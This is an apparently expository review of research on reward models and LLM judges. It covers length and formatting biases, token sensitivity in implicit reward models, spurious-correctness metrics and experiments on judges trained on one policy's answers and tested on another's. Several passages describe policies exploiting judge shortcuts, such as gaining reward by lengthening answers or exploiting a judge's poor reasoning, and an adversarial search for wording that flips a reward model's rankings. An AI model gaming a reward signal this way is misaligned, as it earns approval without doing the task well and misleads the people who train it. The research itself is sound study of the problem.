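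A model can also pick up another model's signature by training on its answers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. A new policy trained on an old policy's answers may therefore keep the habits that an old judge relies on, so the judge may stay accurate.

Recognizing which policy wrote an answer doesn't necessarily help a judge rank two answers. If one policy wrote both, a word it uses often, such as "certainly", will probably appear about as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, so the reward model benefits only from scoring habits that vary with quality. But suppose a dataset pairs answers from two different models, and one model wins 70% of the comparisons. A judge that only recognizes that model's phrasing will be right on 70% of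 the pairs, but will do no better than guessing when a single policy wrote both answers.

### Length

Length is the cue that has been studied the longest. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, with preference measured by votes. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write the worse answers. Singhal and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy.

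| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The last row comes from sorting answers into groups spanning 20 tokens, comparing average scores before and after training within each group, and averaging the differences, with more weight given to groups with more answers. On WebGPT the policy's score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the improvement came from writing more. The share of the improvement that remains among answers of similar length is higher on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit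 and the policy had less room to gain by lengthening them.

Singhal and colleagues also discarded the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues caution that these judges may also be biased toward length.

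A correlation between score and length doesn't prove that length is a shortcut, since longer answers may be more informative. Changing the training data is a better test. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that the preferred answer was longer about as often as it was shorter, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, which suggests that the reward model had learned the cue from its training pairs. Accuracy also fell, to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little else that helped it rank these answers. On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so length imbalance can't be the main explanation there.

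Many different people wrote the Stack Exchange answers, and a reward model trained on them still gave higher scores to longer answers. A reward model can therefore learn to favor length without being fitted to one policy's style.

### Lists, bold text and RM-Bench

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) looks beyond length to lists, links, bold text and emojis, and reports strong biases toward such formatting in GPT-4, leading reward models and human evaluators. Because human evaluators share the bias, a reward model's preference for formatting isn't clearly a shortcut. If annotators favor bold text, a reward model that also favors it is predicting their choices correctly, and collecting more of their labels won't expose a problem.

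The same work finds that a reward model can acquire a significant format bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased. A source policy's occasional formatting habit might therefore be enough to bias a reward model, although the biased data in this experiment was added deliberately.

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, separates formatting from correctness by supplying correct and incorrect answers to each prompt in varying styles. The correct answer typically has the better formatting in the Easy split, both answers have the same formatting in the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the better formatting in the Hard split. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for seven open reward models from 2024 and 2025.

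| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.1% |

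The six Llama models are almost equally accurate on the Normal split, where formatting is equal (73% to 76%), but their scores range from 34% to 54% on the Hard split, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. The Tulu model picks the wrong answer about two times in three on the Hard split, so its 73.8% on the Normal split is a poor guide to how it would score a policy that formats its mistakes well. The prompts stay the same while the styles vary, so harder questions can't explain these gaps. All seven models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may depend less on formatting.

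### Phrasing and implicit reward models

To test for reliance on phrasing, researchers need answers that mean the same thing in different words. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used such answers to compare two ways of scoring text with a language model. An explicit reward model calculates the score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$. An implicit reward model, the kind that DPO produces, scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the reference model is.

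The difference shows up in how one training step on a pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$ changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If training leaves the hidden representations fixed, the explicit score changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score rises if the new answer's representation aligns better with the preferred answer's than with the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through the representation, and representations of sentences with similar meanings tend to be similar.

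For the implicit score, the corresponding formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. The comparison between token $\bar y_k$ of the new answer and token $v_l$ of a training answer $v$ has the coefficient

$$\rho_{k,l}=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\big\langle \pi(\cdot\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,v_{<l})\big\rangle.$$

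The coefficient is positive when the two tokens match. It can be negative when they differ and each would have been likely in the other's place, which is often true of synonyms. A language model's probabilities for the next token sum to one, so raising the probability of "great" lowers that of "excellent". Training on a preferred answer that contains "great" can therefore lower the score of an equally good answer that contains "excellent".

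Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for answers of one token. Each token $v$ has its own output weights $U_v$, and for two such answers to the same prompt,

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\langle U_{y_w}-U_{y_l},\,h_x\rangle.$$

With fixed representations, the training loss changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the training answers. Two tokens that never appeared keep their original difference, so their implicit rewards are tied and accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank the same two tokens correctly if their representations separate good answers from bad ones.

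Razin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that expressed agreement and four rejected answers that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, as one would expect if training had lowered the implicit models' scores for synonyms of the preferred words.

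They then trained both types on UltraFeedback, a set of GPT-4's preferences between answers from several models, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models are more accurate on reworded answers, but rewording also lowers their accuracy more, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4. On this dataset, the evidence that implicit models rely more on tokens is therefore their lower accuracy before the rewording. Razin and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to reliance on tokens too, since held-out answers also use different words from the training answers. Their mathematics experiment is more convincing. Both types scored about 97% on held-out pairs from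 their own training dataset, but on another set of mathematics problems the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

The 8.7-point drop also matters because explicit reward models are the usual kind in RLHF. GPT-4.1 had reworded both answers in each pair, which should have removed the original models' phrasing while keeping the meaning roughly the same. But two of the three reworded test sets were French and Spanish translations, which may be harder for a small model to judge, so some of the drop may come from the change of language rather than the loss of phrasing cues.

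In an earlier comparison, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*) also found that explicit reward models generalize better than implicit ones. They trained both types on each of three preference datasets and tested them on the others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the average gap in accuracy was about three points.

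The two studies had conflicting results on new subject matter. Razin and colleagues found that implicit models trained on UltraFeedback did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues trained models on the same dataset and tested them on the reasoning problems in RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, where the explicit model scored 83% and the implicit one 72%. When they trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the order reversed, with 62% for the explicit model and 74% for the implicit one. Sensitivity to tokens can't account for all of these results.

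*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) deliberately searches for wording that changes a reward model's ranking of two answers. GPT-4o replaces the words to which the model's score is most sensitive, without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the ranking flips. Because the search is designed to find flips, its success is weak evidence of how often a new policy would produce such wording by chance. Another test in the paper adds a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and a sentence to the better answer warning that it may be harmful or misleading. This is a less clean test of phrasing, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less when it comes with a warning.

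### Formatting features inside reward models

The RM-Bench scores show that formatting affects verdicts. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues look for the parts of the network responsible. They use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's hidden state from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. One feature in their experiments is active on the asterisks that mark bold text.

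They first had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting (the asterisks, number signs and dashes that produce bold text, headings and lists) and a copy of each without it. For every feature $j$ and pair $i$, they calculated how much more active the feature was on the formatted version $y_i^{\text{md}}$ than on the plain version $y_i^{\text{pl}}$:

$$d_{i,j}=\bar z_j(x_i,y_i^{\text{md}})-\bar z_j(x_i,y_i^{\text{pl}}).$$

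Here $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average activity over the text's tokens. They rescaled the mean of this difference and a measure of its spread, then ranked the features by the first divided by the second, so a feature ranked highly only if it responded to formatting strongly and consistently. They then set the top ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer, without retraining the model.

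Across the six Llama models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard split and fell by 5.1 on the Easy split. It fell by only 1.0 on the Normal split, where formatting can't decide the verdict. We would expect this pattern from removing a formatting cue, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers directly changed the cue's internal representation. But the intervention also replaces the network's hidden states with the autoencoder's approximations, which alone changes scores somewhat.

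The intervention reduced the average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the formatting effect remained. The remaining reliance on formatting may be spread over more features or lie in later layers, which the researchers did not modify because the autoencoders reproduced them poorly.

The strongest formatting features were mostly in the second to fourth layers. Features identified in the Skywork model also worked in the other five, and Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude that format bias comes from representations the models share rather than from each model's own training, but their results support only part of this. The ability to detect Markdown probably does come from pretraining, since all six reward models descend from Llama 3.1 8B and the autoencoders were trained on that model before it became a judge. But the reward models differ in how much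 weight they give to formatting. Removing the Skywork features raised the Tulu model's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% and lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%, while the same change raised the Hard accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 only from 51.0% to 52.3%. Because the models share their pretraining, this difference must come from later training. The formatting habits of the source policies may have caused it through the preference data, but the six models also differ in training method.

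### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Researchers can also check whether a judge's written reasoning identifies the relevant difference between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but cites the sympathetic answer's bulleted list as the reason.

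Spurious correctness is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose explanations don't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human reviews, Google's Gemini 3 Pro combined the reviews for each pair of responses into a reference explanation. It then extracted the decisive differences from the reference and rejected any judge's explanation that missed them.

RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, had similar verdict accuracy, the usual measure, at 74.7% and 74.1%. However, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a mismatched explanation, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B therefore gave both a correct verdict and a matching explanation for only 30.6% of all pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

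Lai and colleagues also used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy's benchmark scores kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. The policy may have learned to exploit the poor reasons behind RRM-32B's judgments, but this comparison can't establish that because the two judges also differ in size and training.

Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are correct may increase its rate of spurious correctness. After such training, Qwen3-14B's verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The smaller Qwen3-8B's rate of spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6%.

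These rates measure reliance on style only loosely. An explanation can fail the check because it cites a real but less important difference in content. It also may not describe what produced the verdict, since a judge might mention accuracy when its verdict depends on formatting, or the reverse. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest rate of any judge on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, but it was graded against references it had helped write. Although Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, it still had the advantage of being graded against its own way of explaining things.

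### How much of this comes from the source policy?

Evidence that a judge relies on formatting does not show that it learned to do so from one policy. The cue might come from pretraining, from annotators' tastes, or from a tendency shared by most chat models. In the last case, it would still work when the policy changed. To trace a cue to the source policy, researchers would need to compare judges trained on the source policy's pairs with judges trained on the target policy's pairs, and measure how each responds to length, formatting or phrasing. None of these studies makes that comparison.

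The cross-dataset results from Lin and colleagues come closest. These are the scores of explicit reward models that all started from Gemma-2B:

| Training data | UltraFeedback test | HH-RLHF test | Chatbot Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

In the first two rows, the UltraFeedback judge is 14 points better than the HH-RLHF judge on UltraFeedback pairs and 12 points worse on HH-RLHF pairs. This could be specialization to a policy, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelers. People labeled HH-RLHF's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback's answers from several models. People and GPT-4 may judge answers by different criteria, which could explain the 12-point loss. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the UltraFeedback judge does as well as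 the judge trained on Arena data, so new models and human labels don't always reduce accuracy. UltraFeedback is also about fifteen times as large as the Arena set, which may have made up for its poorer match to the Arena pairs.

In one test, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts and GPT-4 as the labeler but took the answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one before and one after further preference training. Implicit reward models trained on the original UltraFeedback answers were again less accurate than explicit ones. Neither type was retrained on Llama 3's answers, so the test can't separate specialization from the possibility that Llama 3's answers are harder to rank.

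## Controlled experiments: training a judge on some models' answers and testing it on others'

When a judge is less accurate on a new model's answers, researchers can train a second judge on those answers and see how much accuracy it recovers. Singh and colleagues designed their study to make this comparison, training some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones, then testing every judge on both.

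### Two groups of models and one set of questions

The main experiment used DeepScaleR, a dataset of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models answered each problem 20 times. The four weak models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts, and the five strong models in 42% to 50%.

Singh and colleagues chose three models from each group to supply the answers. For judges built on Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, the weak answers came from Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the strong answers from Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. Models often struggle to judge their own answers and sometimes favor them, so no judge assessed answers from its own base model. For judges built on Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B replaced the two Llama models.

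Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. The weak-model and strong-model pairs covered the same questions, so the mathematics was equally difficult in both sets, but a strong model's wrong solution may still be harder to recognize.

The judges learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and explanations. Singh and colleagues trained some judges with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a judge to imitate the correct verdicts, some with DPO, and some with both. Each training set had 70,000 examples, and each test set had 2,500 pairs on questions the judges had not trained on. The prompt told the judges to consider only correctness and to ignore style, length and formatting.

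The table shows consistent accuracy, a metric on which random guessing scores 25%. Each cell gives accuracy on weak models' answers, then on strong models' answers.

| Base model | Method | Untrained | Trained on weak answers | Trained on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 30.8 / 27.8 | 46.1 / 41.9 | 44.1 / 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 30.8 / 27.8 | 39.4 / 33.9 | 39.6 / 40.9 |
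| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | 30.8 / 27.8 | 58.5 / 55.3 | 57.6 / 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 33.8 / 29.1 | 45.9 / 41.9 | 42.6 / 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.7 / 53.3 | 58.8 / 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 40.8 / 38.0 | 47.5 / 46.6 | 45.9 / 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 40.8 / 38.0 | 68.6 / 65.4 | 66.3 / 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | 40.8 / 38.0 | 71.4 / 65.2 | 68.5 / 71.1 |

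### Four measures of a judge's shelf life

Singh and colleagues summarize these scores with four differences. $J_{weak}$ and $J_{strong}$ are the judges trained on weak and strong answers, and the subscript on $\mathrm{Acc}$ gives the test set.

| Measure | Definition | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $\mathrm{Acc}_{strong}(J_{weak})-\mathrm{Acc}_{weak}(J_{weak})$ | The old judge is more accurate on new answers than on old ones |
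| RefreshAdvantage | $\mathrm{Acc}_{strong}(J_{strong})-\mathrm{Acc}_{strong}(J_{weak})$ | Training on new answers helps on new answers |
| BackCompatibility | $\mathrm{Acc}_{weak}(J_{strong})-\mathrm{Acc}_{weak}(J_{weak})$ | The new judge beats the old one on old answers |
| CompatibilityShift | $\mathrm{Acc}_{weak}(J_{strong})-\mathrm{Acc}_{strong}(J_{strong})$ | The new judge is more accurate on old answers than on new ones |

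FutureProof is negative in all nine cases, with the weak-trained judges 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that reliably generalize to stronger models. But the base models were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong answers before any judge training, so much of the drop may be because the strong-answer pairs are harder to judge.

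RefreshAdvantage, which compares two judges on the same pairs, is positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points. It is at most 2.0 points with SFT and at least 4.0 with the other two methods.

The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B trained with DPO and claims that larger judges benefit more from new data. In the paper's table of scores, however, that judge gained 4.4 points, and Ministral-8B trained with SFT and DPO together gained 7.6. The table doesn't support the claim about size on this dataset. With DPO alone, Llama-3.1-8B gained the most (7.0 points), and with the combined method Ministral-8B gained more than Mistral-24B.

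BackCompatibility ranges from −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a strong-trained judge can often replace a weak-trained one with little loss. However, all three SFT judges lost more on weak answers than they gained on strong ones, so Singh and colleagues' description of retraining as "universally beneficial" doesn't hold for SFT. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 1.9 points and the gain was 0.3. With the other two methods, any loss on weak answers was smaller than the gain on strong ones.

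### Isolating specialization

None of the four measures isolates specialization, because each also reflects either how hard the pairs are or how good the training data is. Combining the four accuracies removes both effects. Suppose accuracy is a sum of separate contributions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_e(J_t)=m+d_e+q_t+s\,\mathbb{1}[e=t].$$

In this formula, $m$ is a baseline, $d_e$ is the ease of test set $e$, $q_t$ is the general value of training set $t$, and $s$ is the extra accuracy a judge has when its training and test answers come from the same group. Adding the two matched accuracies and subtracting the two mismatched ones leaves only the last term:

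$$\mathrm{Acc}_{strong}(J_{strong})+\mathrm{Acc}_{weak}(J_{weak})-\mathrm{Acc}_{strong}(J_{weak})-\mathrm{Acc}_{weak}(J_{strong})=2s.$$

This quantity, which statisticians call an interaction, also equals RefreshAdvantage minus BackCompatibility. Singh and colleagues don't report it, so the last column below is derived from their published scores. All values are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

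| Base model | Method | FutureProof | Refresh-Advantage | Back-Compatibility | Compatibility-Shift | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 | 4.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 | 5.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 | 3.6 |
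| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 | 8.8 |

The interaction is positive in all nine cases and averages 5.2 points. Since it adds both judges' advantages together, a matched judge gains about 2.6 points on average. With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so an interaction could be off by several points by chance. The nine positive values together are more convincing than any one of them, but they aren't independent because the judges share training data and test questions.

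Averages over the nine cases, also calculated from the published scores, show where the interaction comes from.

| Judge | On weak answers | On strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Training on weak models' answers raised the judges' accuracy by about 19 points on both test sets, so the gain carried over almost completely to strong models' answers. The trained judges' average drop between the two test sets was 3.6 points, nearly the same as the untrained models' 3.5 points. Training on strong answers added another 4.1 points on strong pairs.

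This problem is much milder than in the two-cue example, where a judge fitted to policy A did worse than chance on policy C. In all nine cases here, training a judge on weak answers raised its accuracy on strong answers by 6 to 28 points over the same model without training, though newer data would have raised it further.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two Mistral-family judges on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, business and psychology. FutureProof was again always negative, from −0.1 to −1.8 points, and RefreshAdvantage was always positive, from 1.3 to 4.4. The interaction averaged 1.9 points, compared with 5.4 for the same base models on DeepScaleR. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the generator matters less for knowledge questions than for difficult mathematics. However, the MMLU-Pro judges also trained on 10,000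 examples instead of 70,000, so they may have had less opportunity to specialize.

### Continuing to train the old judge

Developers might prefer to update an existing judge rather than train a new one. To test such an update, Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak answers and trained them on strong answers for one more pass through the data.

| Base model | Test answers | Weak-trained | Continued | Strong-trained |
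|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.3 points on strong answers without losing any on weak ones. Ministral-8B gained nothing on strong answers and lost 1.1 points on weak ones. Mistral-24B gained 0.7 points on strong answers and lost 1.7 on weak ones.

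The paper's text is more favorable, saying that the remaining benefit of training a new judge from scratch approaches zero for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. In the published scores, that benefit is 4.3 and 3.7 points on unseen questions. The text also notes that FutureProof improved for all three judges. This is correct but can mislead, because FutureProof is the difference between two accuracies and so improves when a judge gets worse on old answers. Ministral-8B's FutureProof improved only for this reason, since its accuracy on strong answers didn't rise.

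These results use a DPO setting of $\beta=1$, which keeps the judge relatively close to its starting point. With $\beta=0.1$, which lets it move further, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.5 points on strong answers with continued training, but Mistral-24B lost 3.0 points on strong answers and 4.1 on weak ones. The comparison with new judges isn't quite fair to continued training, because the new judges trained on the strong answers three times and the continued judges only once.

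### New questions and new models

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from the training set. With answers from the same group of models, the judges were on average 4.9 points less accurate on unseen questions than on these familiar ones. The drop was 10.2 points for the strong-trained Mistral-24B judge with SFT and DPO. The untrained models were almost equally accurate on both sets of questions, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. A trained judge may do better on familiar questions because it has memorized their answers.

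New questions can therefore reduce a judge's accuracy as much as answers from new models. During deployment, users' questions and the policy often change together, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy.

The interaction is also larger on familiar questions, averaging 8.1 points instead of 5.2, possibly because the judge memorizes particular mistakes. If weak models often give the same wrong answer to a problem, a judge trained on their solutions can learn to reject that answer, but this won't help when stronger models make different mistakes. Such a judge would be specialized to the weak models without relying on their style. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

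Even on unseen questions, the experiment can't show that style causes the specialization, because the strong models differ from the weak ones in skill, age and typical size as well as writing style. A judge trained on the strong models' answers might learn to catch subtler errors or follow unfamiliar solution methods.

Each judge learned from three models, so a habit peculiar to one of them would have helped on only part of the training data. Each group also contained one model from each of the same three families, and new models may share habits with their predecessors. The study may therefore underestimate how much a judge specializes when it learns from a single policy. But successive generations of models probably differ more than a policy does before and after one round of RLHF.

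### One source policy at a time

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained each judge on one model's outputs and tested it on three models. The judges predict whether an AI agent succeeded at a task, such as resolving a customer's request with software tools. A text-embedding model turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small network combines these into a representation of the whole attempt. At test time, the judge receives four successful and four failed attempts by the target model at the same task, and compares each new attempt with the average of each group.

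The scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure by the same model at the same task. It is therefore a form of pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
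| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 0.844 | 0.892 | 0.837 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 0.841 | 0.868 | 0.874 |
| Qwen and GPT | 0.801 | 0.885 | 0.868 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

Among the judges trained on a single model's attempts, the one trained on the target model's is always the most accurate. These matched judges average 0.858, and mismatched ones average 0.795. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because all the judges are tested on the same attempts for each target model. Better training data can't explain it either, because the best judge changes with the target model. Applying the interaction formula to each pair of models gives a matching advantage of 5 to 7.5 points per judge. This isn't directly comparable to the 2.6 points from Singh and colleagues, who required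 the right verdict in both answer orders.

Training on two models raises the average on the third from 0.795 to 0.835, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap. Gill and colleagues attribute the improvement to model diversity, because the underlying tasks are the same. The larger pools also contain more attempts, though every judge trained for the same number of steps.

Changing the subject of the questions affected a judge's accuracy more than changing the model that answered them. When Gill and colleagues tested judges on a benchmark they had not trained on, the judges did no better than an untrained network, no matter how many other benchmarks they had trained on. As with the unseen mathematics questions, accuracy depended heavily on the training tasks.

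Unlike the reward models used to train chat assistants, these judges see labeled examples from the target model before they score it, and they still lose accuracy on unfamiliar models. But they are also small networks trained from scratch, which may generalize less well than judges built on large language models. The matrix doesn't show that style causes the loss, since two agents may differ in the actions they take and the ways they fail. There seems to be no equivalent matrix for reward models that are each trained on preferences between one policy's chat answers.

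The open-source project RLHFlow has published part of such a comparison for mathematics. It trained outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, and process reward models, which score each step, on solutions from either Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-7B. It then used each reward model to choose the best of 1,024 solutions by DeepSeek-7B. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems).

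| Reward model | Source of training solutions | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | DeepSeek-7B | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| Outcome | Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 54.9% |
| Process | DeepSeek-7B | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| Process | Mistral-7B | 91.9% | 56.9% |

The matched reward model did better in three of the four comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.1 points. In the fourth, the outcome model trained on Mistral's solutions beat the matched one by 2.5 points. RLHFlow doesn't report the reverse test, in which both kinds of reward model choose among Mistral's solutions, so the interaction can't be calculated. Choosing from 1,024 solutions is a different task from ranking a random pair, because one wrong solution with a very high score is enough to cause a mistake.

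Adapting a reward model to one policy can make it better for training another. The method in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating a policy and updating its reward model. When the researchers used the adapted reward models to train a different policy, Mistral-7B, its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was up to 4.8 points higher than with the original reward model. They did not compare this with a reward model adapted to Mistral-7B itself, which might have done better.

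### Translated answers and other judges' test sets

Earlier experiments changed more than the policy and usually lacked a retrained judge, so they provide weaker evidence about specialization. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and tested it on prompts and answers translated into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, 65.7% when only the answers were, and 64.4% when both were.

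The reward model was therefore more sensitive to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar prompts. This is consistent with the large effect of new questions on mathematics judges, because translating a prompt doesn't change what it asks. But machine translation may make two summaries harder to tell apart, and LeVine and colleagues didn't train a reward model on translated answers to see how much accuracy it could recover.

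They also found that the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points when the answers were translated. In another test, they randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words. With a few edits, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many edits, confidence fell too, and the gap became smaller than on the original answers. If a change of policy has the same effect, reward models might be most overconfident on answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. But LeVine and colleagues caution that random edits don't represent any real shift.

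To detect unfamiliar answers automatically, they calculated an energy score from the two rewards in each pair:

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}\big).$$

With English prompts, this score distinguished translated answers from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73, better than guessing but far from reliable. The score also has a theoretical weakness, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward, and so doesn't require familiar answers to receive higher rewards than unfamiliar ones.

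In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested publicly released judges on each other's test sets. The judges included three that compare answers in pairs, and GPT-4 served as a reference.

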